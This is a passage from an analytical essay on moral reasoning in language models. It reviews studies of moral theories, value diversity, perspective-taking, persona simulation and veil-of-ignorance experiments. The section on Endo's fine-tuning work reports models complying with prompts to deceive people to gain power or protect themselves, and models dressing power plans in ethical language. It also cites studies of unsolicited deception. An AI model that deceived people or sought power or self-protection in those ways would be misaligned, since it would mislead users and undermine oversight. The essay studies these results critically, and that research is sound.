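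*MoReBench* describes this as partiality towards Kantian and utilitarian ethics, but the prompts specified which theory to use. The scores therefore measure how well a model reasons within each theory, not which theory it favours. Kantian and utilitarian ethics are also rivals, so doing well at both hardly suggests a single theory. Scores differed much more between models than between theories. On virtue ethics, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7%. Some of that gap may come from the method, because developers of closed models often release only a summary of the reasoning, which gives the judge less to assess.

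In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) had dozens of models decide whom a self-driving car should save in 640 imagined accidents and let them choose their own reasons. A judge model sorted those reasons into 16 kinds. Eight counted as consequentialist because they appealed to outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and the other eight as deontological because they appealed to duties or principles, such as treating everyone equally.

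Models gave more deontological reasons when they reasoned before deciding, and more consequentialist ones when they decided first and explained afterwards. More capable models leaned towards deontological reasons when the two groups at risk were the same size, and towards consequentialist reasons when one group was larger.

The labels are rough, as Samway and colleagues admit. Picking at random counts as deontological, and so does "save the vulnerable", although someone could defend the latter by its consequences. When each group contains one person, there is no larger group to save. Even so, a committed monist would not change theories because someone asked for the explanation after the decision instead of before. The models, which date from 2025 or earlier, seem to have drawn on whichever considerations the case and the question made prominent. That is closer to pluralism than to monism,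 although a pluralist would also want a better reason to change than the order of the question.

### A narrower range of values

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found better evidence that models simplify. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, rewrote them to remove the forum's style, and compared the values that people and models mentioned when explaining their verdicts. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

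Models and people shared nine of their top ten values, so models seem to have picked up the most common human concerns and neglected much of the rest. People were more likely to mention values such as inclusivity, communication and child welfare. Models also matched people's verdicts well when people agreed, but did much worse when they were divided. In those cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict repeatedly.

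The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Many different people replied to each dilemma, whereas most of the model answers came from asking the same model repeatedly. One thoughtful person who answered a question thirty times would probably mention fewer values than thirty people would. Ten values are also far too many for monism. When Russo and colleagues put typical human values for each topic into the prompt, the diversity of the models' values rose by 13.1%, so instructions can reduce some of the narrowness.

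A narrow range of values can also have causes other than training for coherence. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) tested leading models on realistic dilemmas and found that their value preferences were remarkably similar, but that they applied them inconsistently. The similarity may therefore come from shared features of their training data, or from people's preference for a certain kind of answer.

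### Models that deliberate in groups

One experiment put models under pressure to agree. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable it was to break a moral norm for the greater good. Each model did this first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of itself, which discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment.

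In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, all six models became more accepting of the harm in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three. The estimated odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups (a log-odds effect of 0.594). Ratings did not change significantly for harms caused less directly, such as by flipping a switch. Human groups show a similar shift, which other researchers have traced to people paying more attention to consequences.

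The models may have become more permissive rather than more utilitarian, so this result may not show that pressure for agreement favours utilitarianism. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups of Llama 3.3 also judged decisions with the worst overall outcomes more favourably, which a utilitarian would reject. Their explanation is also hard to assess, because they write that groups became more impartial between people, as utilitarians recommend, but most of their estimates for individual models indicate the opposite.

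Agreement between speakers is also different from coherence within an outlook. Two copies of a model could agree about pushing the man while contradicting everything they said about promises. The groups also exchanged arguments while trying to reach a consensus, so the experiment can't show whether the arguments or the need to agree changed their ratings. A comparison with groups that discussed the dilemmas without having to agree would help separate the two effects.

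None of these studies isolates the effect of pressure for coherence on which moral theory a model favours. To do so, a developer could train some copies of a model to give the same verdict across rewordings, others to explain their verdicts with as few principles as possible, and a control group on the same amount of its own unselected answers. People would then compare the copies' verdicts on cases such as Nadia's, where a simple principle conflicts with a steady conviction. The developer could repeat the training with models that start out more concerned with promises than with welfare, to find out whether training for simplicity favours welfare in particular or whichever principle covers most of the original verdicts.

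## Whether simulated perspectives supply sympathetic imagination

How someone judges Nadia's promise depends partly on how well they can picture what the boat meant to her uncle and what the money would do for the children. A developer can prompt a model to describe a case as each affected person would see it, or train it to do this without being asked. David Hume and Adam Smith both treated this kind of imagination as a source of moral judgment, and their accounts help show how much of it a language model could supply.

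### What Hume and Smith ask of sympathy

Hume thought that ideas and feelings differ mainly in liveliness. He also held that ideas can gain liveliness from other sources through association in the imagination, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to 17th and 18th Century Theories of Emotions* explains. For example, a woman who hears her neighbour sobbing through the wall forms an idea of his grief. When that idea becomes lively enough, she starts to grieve a little herself.

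Smith paid more attention to the other person's situation. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he wrote that we come to feel for others by "changing places in fancy with the sufferer", and that the more vividly we imagine their pain, the more we feel.

Neither philosopher thought the strength of this feeling was a reliable guide. Smith observed that when we see a blow about to fall on someone's leg, we draw back our own, but our hurt is very slight compared with the victim's. Hume noticed that people sympathise more with those close to them, and thought they correct for this by judging from a point of view that others can share.

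Sympathy in this tradition involves four steps, and a person can take some without the others. Suppose a council officer has to decide whether to cancel the 4.40 a.m. bus that Blessing, a hospital cleaner, takes to work. He may know that she would be frightened to walk instead. He may also picture the road in January, with no pavement and lorries going past. Picturing it may move him. Finally, he may give her fear due weight against the other things the money could pay for, such as a minibus for a pensioners' day centre.

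Due weight matters most for the decision, and the officer can hardly give it reliably without knowing how the change would affect Blessing. People usually get from knowledge to due weight by imagining vividly and being moved, but these can also mislead them. If the officer has met Blessing and none of the pensioners, he may keep the bus when the minibus would have been the better choice. An experienced officer might weigh Blessing's interests and the pensioners' fairly without feeling much. So moral improvement requires vivid imagining and being moved only if nothing else can lead from knowledge to due weight.

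*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) relies on a similar distinction between understanding how someone feels and feeling it too. Street suggests that a model's inferences about people's minds are useful evidence of what those people value only if the inferences are accurate, and are useful in practice only if the model can act on them appropriately.

### Working out what someone believes

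Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, tested an early method for the first of these tasks. In one of their examples, a barista fills a cup with whole milk, and a colleague swaps it for oat milk without her seeing. A model asked what she believes is in the cup may say oat milk, because it reports what is true instead of what she thinks. The method uses two prompts:

1. The model reads the story and lists the events that the barista knows about.
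2. The model answers the question from that list, without seeing the rest of the story.

Wilf and colleagues compared this with asking the model to answer straight away and with asking it to reason step by step first. On the ToMI benchmark's questions about false beliefs, GPT-3.5 scored 67.25% when it answered straight away, 34% with step-by-step reasoning and 81% with the two prompts. GPT-4 scored 25.5%, 74.25% and 87.75%, respectively. On a second benchmark, BigTOM, the two prompts helped GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4, which scored 92% with them and 93.25% with step-by-step reasoning. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%.

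The separate list seems to have caused the improvement. When a single prompt asked for both steps, GPT-3.5's score on ToMI fell to 58.75%. Two prompts that asked for general reasoning first, with no mention of perspective, scored 31.75%. When people wrote the lists, GPT-3.5 reached 96% on both benchmarks, so it could use an accurate perspective well but often failed to produce one.

These models date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method also works by leaving out information, which suits stories whose narrator knows everything, but understanding real people usually requires inferring something nobody has stated. Wilf and colleagues tested the method on 30 questions about real-life situations, including one about why someone had not replied to a romantic message. GPT-3.5 correctly guessed from a passing mention of studying that the person was busy with schoolwork.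 In another case, it wrote a detailed perspective based on a premise it had made up.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model cares about anyone. The colleague who knows what the barista believes can warn her, or can make sure she gets the blame when a customer complains.

### Imagining everyone a decision affects

Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues (2024), in *Skin-in-the-Game*, came closer to what Smith described. Their method puts a series of questions to a model before it judges someone's action:

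1. Who are the people involved?
2. What are the main character's motives, and are they socially acceptable?
3. What could happen to each person as a result?
4. Imagining yourself as each person in turn, how much does the action affect you?
5. What are the best and worst possible consequences, and how likely are they?
6. What do the likely outcomes amount to?

Sel and colleagues call the fourth question the "empathy exercise". They describe the whole procedure as an attempt to find

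a* = argmaxₐ E[ Agg(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)) ],

where a is an action, x is one of its possible outcomes, uₖ(x) is how good that outcome is for person k, E is the average over outcomes, and Agg is a rule for combining the effects on different people.

Most of the moral difficulty is in choosing Agg. Suppose replacing the bus with the minibus is worth −8 to Blessing and +1 to each of ten pensioners, and leaving things alone is worth 0 to everyone. If Agg sums these values, the change scores +2 and the officer should make it, but if Agg takes the lowest, the change scores −8 and he should not. Sel and colleagues mention more than one possible rule, but their prompts don't specify which to use. The procedure therefore helps a model consider everyone but doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

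They compared it with asking for an immediate answer, with step-by-step reasoning, and with Thought Experiment, an earlier method that also asks a series of questions but uses a single perspective. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the benchmark's labels.

| Method | MMLU Moral Scenarios: GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 | Moral Stories: GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 | ETHICS commonsense: GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 |
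|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 42 / 78 | 86 / 84 | 81 / 97 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 52 / 80 | 88 / 88 | 92 / 94 |
| Thought Experiment | 54 / 60 | 89 / 91 | 96 / 95 |
| Skin-in-the-Game | 71 / 86 | 94 / 96 | 96 / 99 |

When Sel and colleagues added the questions one at a time, the empathy exercise and the risk assessment helped most. But some of the largest gains may have little to do with empathy. Each item in the MMLU test joins two unrelated stories and asks the model to choose among four combinations of verdicts. Considering the people in each story separately would help a model keep the stories apart, and Sel and colleagues credit their method with handling unrelated stories independently. On the ETHICS items, which don't join unrelated stories, GPT-3.5 did as well with Thought Experiment as with their method.

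The scores also measure agreement with annotators, mostly about cases where right and wrong are fairly clear. A model that wrote a moving account of Blessing's walk and one that merely recognised a familiar kind of wrongdoing could get the same score. The method changes only the prompt, so any improvement is temporary.

### Fine-tuning on a moral perspective

Fine-tuning could make the change last. Endo (2026), in *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, reports a "perspective-based" method that greatly reduced deception in one model. However, "perspective" here means a general moral outlook, not the viewpoint of an affected person. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral reasoning into six stages, from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to acting on universal principles. Endo trained models to reason at Stage 6, as follows:

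1. GPT-4o wrote 50 dilemmas in Japanese, and an expert in moral development checked them.
2. The model answered each dilemma in its usual way.
3. The model rated its own answer by Kohlberg's stages. Endo did not use these ratings in training.
4. The model rewrote the answer to appeal to principles such as justice, dignity and fairness, and experts checked the result.
5. Endo fine-tuned the models on the rewritten answers, then trained them to prefer those to the original ones.

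Two reviewers scored the models on 20 new dilemmas, and every model's average stage rose. GPT-4o went from 4.7 to 6.0 in Japanese, and Llama3-70B from 5.1 to 5.6. Endo then gave the models 40 prompts that cast them as a character allowed to deceive people to gain power or protect itself. A response counted as deceptive if the model went along with the request.

GPT-4o's rate of deception fell from 62.5% to 12.5% in Japanese and from 45% (18 responses) to 22.5% (9 responses) in English. The fall in Japanese is much too large to attribute to chance, but the fall in English is borderline. After training, the larger Llama model still complied with 87.5% of the requests and the smaller one with 75%. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 22.5% to 37.5%, which was not statistically significant.

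Endo says the Qwen models learned to "weaponize" ethical language. In Endo's example, a model prompted for a plan to gain as much power and influence as possible responds with one based on universal ethical principles. The ethical language could be a cunning justification, but the model could also be following the prompt in the style it had just learned.

The difference between model families is hard to explain because Endo fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service and the others with a method that adjusts far fewer parameters. Endo thinks this difference in method probably accounts for most of the gap. An earlier version of the work, *Vertical Moral Growth*, reported results only for GPT-4o, so the wider comparison was worth making. The later paper also needs caution because its reference list contains an entry described as a "plausible entry constructed based on the user's text".

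Most importantly, the experiment compared each model only with its untrained version. It had no comparison group trained on, say, 50 plain statements that deception is wrong, so it can't show whether the Stage 6 outlook caused the change. Simpler measures that don't ask a model to imagine anyone's point of view can also make it more honest. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced deception in eight of 18 models playing a simple game. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models recommended honesty more often when they reasoned first, and more often still when they reasoned for longer.

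High scores on Kohlberg's scale are not very informative either, because models tend to get them anyway. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, classified more than 600 answers from 13 models and put 86% of them at Stages 5 and 6, compared with roughly 20% for people. Asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Most models gave reasons that broadly fitted their choices, but some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch "moral decoupling". They take both the mismatch and the high scores as evidence of "moral ventriloquism", in which training teaches a model to sound morally mature without the development that makes people mature. The mismatch is better evidence for this than the unusual distribution of stages, which is weak evidence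 because models don't have to develop in the same order as children.

### Whether the imagined people are like real ones

None of these methods helps much if the model imagines the wrong person. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, distinguishes three ways in which a model might imitate someone. Applied to a model that speaks as a night-shift cleaner, they are:

- **Copying vocabulary.** The model mentions sore feet and cold bus stops.
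- **Copying average opinions.** The model supports bus subsidies about as often as cleaners do in surveys.
- **Reconstructing how a person weighs things.** The model makes the trade-offs a cleaner would make. Perhaps she would accept a later bus if the hospital moved her shift, but not a taxi voucher, because drivers often cancel.

Neuman thinks only the last would justify treating the model as a serious simulation of someone's moral reasoning. It would also be the most useful to the council officer, who can probably guess obvious facts, such as that cleaners have sore feet.

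Neuman proposes giving the same dilemmas to real people and to models assigned matching identities, then comparing their reasons, the variety of their answers and their reactions when their own interests are at stake. People whose circumstances suggest conflicting views, such as religious progressives, make particularly good tests because no single stereotype covers them. Neuman also suggests using invented groups, so that a model can't rely on familiar associations. The paper reports no results from these tests, but other researchers have compared simulated people with real ones.

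Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, ran studies with 3,200 people in the United States and four models from 2023. They asked the models to speak from the perspective of 16 identities, such as a Black woman, a member of Generation Z or a person with impaired vision, and compared the answers with what members of each group wrote and what outsiders wrote when imitating a member.

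For some groups, the models sounded more like the outsiders than like members of the group. When asked what life is like in America for a member of the group, they showed this pattern in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. The comparisons covered four models and six measures of similarity. Asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 began by saying that it could not fully see the crowds at the border. The models did not show this pattern when they judged whether messages were offensive, a task on which identity made little difference.

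Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because online text rarely identifies its author. When the words "blind person" do appear, a sighted person may well have written them. Replacing a group label with a name associated with the group, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought the answers closer to what Black participants wrote.

The models also "flattened" the groups, portraying their members as more alike than they really are. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. They often described being non-binary in terms of other people ignoring one's pronouns, while one real participant wrote of using both "he" and "they". Making GPT-4's output more random did not make its answers as varied as those of real people, even at a setting that produced nonsense.

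Wang and colleagues blame the flattening on training that rewards a model for predicting likely text, and expect it to persist as long as developers train models that way. This explanation is doubtful. A model that predicts text perfectly gives each continuation the probability it has in the training data, so its random samples would be as varied as the data. Later fine-tuning, which favours certain kinds of answer, is a likelier cause, and all four models had been fine-tuned. If that is right, different fine-tuning might reduce the flattening.

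Newer models have a related fault. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with real answers to a US survey and a survey of 63 countries. Each model received a person's demographic details and had to answer as that person. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers came from differences between groups. The usual formula for this share is

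Σ n_g (ȳ_g − ȳ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is one person's answer, ȳ is the average answer, and ȳ_g is the average in group g, which has n_g members. It is 0 if all the groups have the same average and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer.

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The models exaggerated the importance of identity for nearly every combination of question and group, and the more capable models were no better. None of the models predicted individuals' answers better than a simple table of what people with the same characteristics usually say. On the international survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the simple methods.

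So a model can understate the differences within a group while exaggerating those between groups. An officer who relied on such simulations might conclude that cleaners and pensioners want opposite things, even though many cleaners have elderly parents who use the day centre.

Chen and colleagues tested only prompts that list demographic facts, and richer descriptions may work better. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) cites research in which models resembled real participants more closely when given a personal history and a set of values. But according to work cited in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), simulated populations drifted further from real outcomes as models generated more details about their members. Where the details come from probably matters, because a model learns something about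 Blessing when she says that taxi drivers cancel on her, but learns nothing about her by making up her childhood.

Real details may not be enough either. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model received information about how individual participants had behaved, but the group members it simulated were still more alike than the real ones.

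Human sympathy has similar faults. Wang and colleagues mention studies in which sighted people wore blindfolds to learn about blindness. The blindfold makes Smith's changing of places almost literal, but an hour in one is more like suddenly losing one's sight than like having lived without it for 30 years. People therefore have no perfect method for models to copy. But a person who misunderstands a blind colleague may be corrected the next day, whereas a model usually starts its next conversation with no information about its mistake.

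### Understanding without being moved

Even if the model describes Blessing's fear perfectly, critics can still say that sympathy requires feeling, and that the model may be no better than someone who understands suffering and doesn't care. Viktor, a debt collector, knows how a call at seven in the morning affects a recent widow, and he can picture her looking at the telephone and hoping it will stop. He calls at that hour because frightened people pay, so his knowledge and imagination make him more dangerous.

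The case shows that simulating people accurately and vividly doesn't by itself improve a model's moral sensibility. Training a model only to describe people's inner lives might make it better at writing fiction or at defrauding people.

One reply is that a sensibility improves through a change in what it responds to and how strongly, so Viktor's failing need not be a missing inner experience. Suppose he starts calling after ten, offers the widow more time to pay, and keeps doing so when it costs him commission and nobody is checking. He now treats her fear as a reason to leave her alone, where he used to treat it as a means of getting money. Most people would say he had improved before they asked whether he felt a pang, and they would not be impressed if he felt terrible every morning but went on calling at seven.

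The reply suits quasi-realism. Expressivists connect moral attitudes with motivation, so being moved by another person's suffering has to mean at least that it affects what one chooses, which doesn't obviously require feeling distress. Anthropic's experiments with emotion concepts suggest that something inside a model can influence its choices somewhat as feelings influence people's, whether or not the model feels anything.

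Feeling may still be hard to replace. Huck had no principle that told him to protect Jim, but he responded out of sympathy anyway. A model that had learned a list of harms to weigh might miss one that wasn't on the list. This is a good reason to test models on unfamiliar kinds of suffering. It is also a reason to doubt that they will do well, though it doesn't prove that they can't.

Some people also value sympathy for its own sake. A patient may want a visitor who is sorry she is ill, rather than one who has only concluded, correctly, that she needs visiting. A quasi-realist can agree that a model without feelings lacks something admirable, but the model's sensibility could still improve.

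A developer could test for the relevant change by varying the harm and the style of description separately. Let p(h, d) be the probability that a model recommends cancelling the bus when the harm to Blessing is h and the description is d. The harm is small if another bus leaves ten minutes later, and large if she has to walk three miles in the dark. The description either states this plainly or makes the reader picture it. Then

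S = p(small, plain) − p(large, plain)

measures how much the harm itself matters to the model, and

V = p(large, plain) − p(large, vivid)

measures how much the vivid writing adds. Suppose the three probabilities start at 90%, 70% and 30%, so that S is 20 points and V is 40. If training changed them to 90%, 30% and 30%, S would be 60 and V would be 0. The model would then respond to a plain statement of the harm as it used to respond only to a vivid one, which is roughly what it means for someone to have the imagination to do without being shown. If training raised V instead, the model would merely have become easier to sway with good writing.

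Someone would still have to judge whether a 60-point drop gives Blessing due weight or too much. But comparisons like this would come closer to measuring sympathetic imagination than scores for tracking beliefs, matching annotators' labels or refusing to scheme.

### What consulting people adds

The council officer could also ask Blessing. She might tell him that she can manage the walk, but that the bus is the only place where she sees her sister, who is on her way home from her own night shift. Neither the officer nor a model would probably think of that. Wang and colleagues give a real example of what people miss when others speak for a group. Carers and relatives of people with autism have often argued for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted to be included and to face less stigma. A model trained on what the relatives wrote could simulate an autistic person in great detail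 and still be wrong about what that person wants.

Consultation also lets people object to how they are represented. If the officer writes in his summary that cleaners mainly care about fares, Blessing can tell him this is wrong. A simulated Blessing might well accept the summary, since the same model may have written both the summary and her replies.

Neuman adds that people have political standing as well as opinions, so a government can't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say. He calls this substitution "technocratic ventriloquism". The objection would apply even if the simulation were perfect, just as a court that could predict a defendant's testimony word for word would still have to let her give it.

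But asking people has limits too. A meeting may miss cleaners who work night shifts. Nobody can ask Nadia's uncle what he would want now. A model that hears only Omar's side of a quarrel usually can't contact his brother, and models' verdicts already change too easily depending on who tells the story. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be a reasonable supplement, for example in a pilot study or when taking part would distress people. In such cases, a model can at least say it is guessing and ask the user what the other person has said.

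A simulation can also be designed to affect its user emotionally. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a person plays one role in a simulated land-use dispute and models play the others. In an illustrative experiment, a user who played a researcher was left frustrated and disappointed when their technically sound advice was only partly followed. One user's reaction is very little evidence, and stereotyped characters could lead users to sympathise with people who don't exist. Still, the approach avoids the objection about feeling, because any sympathy it produces is the user's.

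Developers could use consultation to improve the simulations. They could pay cleaners, tenants and carers to describe how particular decisions affected them, and have a model predict each account before it sees the real one. The cleaners could then mark what the model had left out or invented. GPT-3.5's high scores with perspectives written by people suggest that better accounts can make a large difference, at least when a model has to work out what someone believes. But better accounts would not settle how to combine them, because Blessing and the pensioners could each describe their situation perfectly and sincerely think that their own need was greater.

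## Veil-of-ignorance and impartial-spectator procedures in models

The council officer could ask Blessing and the pensioners which service they would keep if none of them knew who took the early bus and who went to the day centre. Or he could ask what a well-informed stranger from another town, who will never use either service, would decide. The first question uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, and the second uses Adam Smith's impartial spectator. A developer can put either question into a prompt, hoping the model will weigh everyone's interests fairly.

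### What each device leaves out

Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", a situation he called the "original position". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, gender, talents, religion or idea of a good life. They needn't be kind to take other people's interests into account, because anyone who might turn out to be a night cleaner has a selfish reason to care what happens to night cleaners.

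Smith's impartial spectator knows who everyone is. He can know that Blessing would have to walk three miles in the dark, and that one of the pensioners speaks to nobody on days without a minibus. He can sympathise with both, but he gains nothing from either decision. Smith thought people could consult such a spectator in their own minds. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (Tomczak, 2023) suggests that AI could give this inner spectator a broader view. It also reports some common criticisms of Smith: the spectator shares his society's biases, there is no clear way to question him, and nobody can tell in advance whether his advice is justified. An AI system trained on that society's writing seems open to the same criticisms.

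Of the qualities on Blackburn's list, the veil mainly serves coherence. A man who supports a principle while he is rich and drops it when he becomes poor is treating like cases differently, and the veil prevents this. It also exercises imagination, because the chooser has to consider living in every position. But it withholds information, and the chooser has no particular person to be sensitive to. The impartial spectator relies on information, sensitivity and imagination, and needs some maturity to stay calm while sympathising with both sides. Having no stake doesn't make him coherent, though, since he could be moved by Blessing one day and by the pensioners the next.

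### The same veil, different answers

Suppose policy X would give 90 people 100 units of welfare each and another 10 people 10 units each, while policy Y would give all 100 people 80 units each. A chooser behind the veil will be one of the 100 but doesn't know which.

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi gave his chooser an equal chance of being anyone. X then offers an average of

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91

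units, and Y offers 80, so Harsanyi's chooser picks X. Rawls thought the chooser should compare the worst position under each option and pick the option whose worst position is better, which philosophers call the maximin rule. The worst position is 10 under X and 80 under Y, so Rawls's chooser picks Y.

*Breaking the Legend* (2010) summarises Rawls's reasons for this caution. His veil hides the probabilities too, so the chooser wouldn't know that 90 people in 100 do well under X. He also thought the worst position under his own principles would be good enough that people wouldn't be eager to gamble for more, while utilitarian principles might leave somebody in an unacceptable position. These reasons are convincing if 10 units means going hungry and 80 means living comfortably, but much weaker if 10 units means living comfortably and 100 means owning a yacht.

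*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains that the two rules also require different comparisons between people. Harsanyi's chooser has to know how much better off one person is than another, whereas Rawls's only has to know who is worse off. Rawls also applied his rule only to what he called primary goods, such as income and opportunities.

Small changes to the example can reverse Harsanyi's answer. Suppose the units are income instead of welfare, and each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. The gamble in X is then worth the same as a certain income of

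100^0.9 × 10^0.1 ≈ 79.4

units, so the chooser narrowly prefers Y. Or suppose the chooser has an equal chance of belonging to either group, instead of an equal chance of being any person. X then averages only (100 + 10) / 2 = 55, and Y wins easily.

A prompt that says only "decide from behind a veil of ignorance" specifies none of this. The model has to supply a rule, probabilities and a way of measuring welfare, and the user may not notice that it has. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such cases with the formula

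y = argmaxₐ V_θ(a, x),

where x is the prompt, a is a possible answer, and V_θ scores answers by some criterion θ. In its example, one student has better grades and another has greater financial need, and the prompt asks who should receive a scholarship without saying what the scholarship is for. If the user supplies the criterion, the answer can be correct by that criterion. If the criterion is hidden, the paper calls the answer biased, however useful it may be. The model can avoid bias by asking which criterion applies, but then the user doesn't get a decision. With X and Y, a model could be more helpful by explaining that X is better on average and Y is better for the worst off, and then saying which it favours and why.

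### What people choose behind a veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested which principle people would choose for an AI assistant. Across five studies, 2,508 people did a tree-harvesting task, each in a group with three bots, though most were told the other members were human. The group's four fields ranged from sparse to dense. The assistant could either help whoever had the sparsest field or collect as many trees as possible by working in the dense ones. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose between these principles, and others didn't.

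In four of the studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high behind the veil. The exception was a study that showed the principles as charts and called them only "Principle A" and "Principle B". Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people may need the principles described in words to reason morally about the choice. They may be right, but the study had only 235 participants and could have missed a modest effect.

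Participants then received a new field and chose again for an imaginary extra round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now had a dense field, so they would gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. People who had chosen to maximise the harvest usually dropped that principle when it stopped benefiting them, whether or not they had chosen behind the veil.

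Weidinger and colleagues relate this to reflective equilibrium, but it falls far short of that, since participants only repeated one choice a few minutes later and didn't have to revise any verdicts or background theories. The result still suggests that choices made behind the veil depended less on self-interest.

The reason the veil had this effect is less certain. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in their choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But they gave their reasons after the harvest, and someone who has chosen to help the worst off will probably call that fair, so the reasons may only restate the choice. Weidinger and colleagues cite better evidence from an earlier experiment. People behind a veil gave more priority to the worst off when their decision affected others than when it affected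 only themselves, a difference that caution alone wouldn't explain.

The participants also lived in the UK, at least in the main studies, and had only two principles to choose from. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) reports mixed results from experiments in which people choose before or after learning their role. Several found no clear difference, but when there was a difference, people tended to be more considerate behind the veil.

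### What models choose behind a veil

An earlier experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer offered people more options. Groups of five students had to agree on a principle for distributing income before learning which income class they would each be in, and the principle then affected how much money they took home. They could maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum for everyone, or the average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor.

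*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, by Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents and also compared Chinese with US models. The table shows how many groups agreed on each principle.

| Principle | People | AI agents, main experiment | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
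| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

Neither Rawls's rule nor Harsanyi's was popular with people. Most groups preferred a compromise with a guaranteed minimum, but the policy this favours depends on how high the minimum is set. A minimum of 50 units would favour policy Y, while a minimum of 5 would allow X.

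Groups of Chinese models chose Rawls's rule 14 times, and groups of US models chose it four times. The language the researchers used to describe the agents also mattered. With English descriptions, 30 of 34 groups chose the average with a guaranteed minimum. With Spanish descriptions, only 17 did, and 15 groups failed to agree. The veil was the same each time, so the differences came from the models' existing tendencies.

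The similarity between people and models in the main experiment is harder to interpret. Frohlich and Oppenheimer published their results in a well-known book in 1992, so the models may have learned what people chose. The agents also had only symbolic payoffs, so they had nothing to lose from a bad draw.

Language also mattered when Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, tested prompts that offer a model moral considerations to reason with. Maximin reasoning was among the most helpful considerations in English, while contractarianism helped more in Korean and Chinese. The researchers link these differences to cultural traditions, but they used a small model, which had to judge what a described character would find acceptable. The test therefore measured how well the model understood the character's values, not whether its own judgment was fair.

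### The view from everywhere

Critics of Rawls doubt that people can really forget who they are. A rich man who imagines being poor still has a rich man's memories. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) suggested that algorithms avoid this problem because they have no self to be concerned about. Neuman develops the idea for language models, which have no class, race or childhood but have learned from people with many different identities. Rawls sought impartiality by removing identities, but a model might approach it by accumulating them, and Neuman calls the result a "view from everywhere".

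Suppose that a model recommends a tax to help poor families. Neuman describes four mechanisms that could produce such an impartial-sounding answer:

- **Rawlsian abstraction.** The model disregards people's identities, protects basic liberties and gives priority to the worst off.
- **Averaging.** It produces a statistical compromise among the positions in its training data.
- **Dominant discourse.** It repeats the norms of the educated, English-speaking professionals who wrote much of that data.
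- **Learned universalism.** Fine-tuning has rewarded it for talking about fairness and inclusion.

The recommendation could read the same in every case, so Neuman proposes tests that change the situation. A researcher could ask the model for a decision without assigning it an identity, then tell it that it is rich or poor, and then tell it that it doesn't know which it will be. Neuman would also vary the probabilities, comparing an equal chance of becoming each person with chances weighted by population. These are equivalent, since an equal chance of being each person already gives larger groups more weight. It would be more useful to compare an equal chance of being each person with an equal chance of belonging to each group, since Harsanyi's choice between X and Y depends on which of these is used.

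Neuman suggests using invented groups called the Orins, Belans and Taves, each with a stated size, income, level of health and exposure to risk. If a model helps the Taves because they are the poorest, it should make the same decision when the researcher renames them after a real group and keeps the figures the same. If its decision changes, it is responding to the name.

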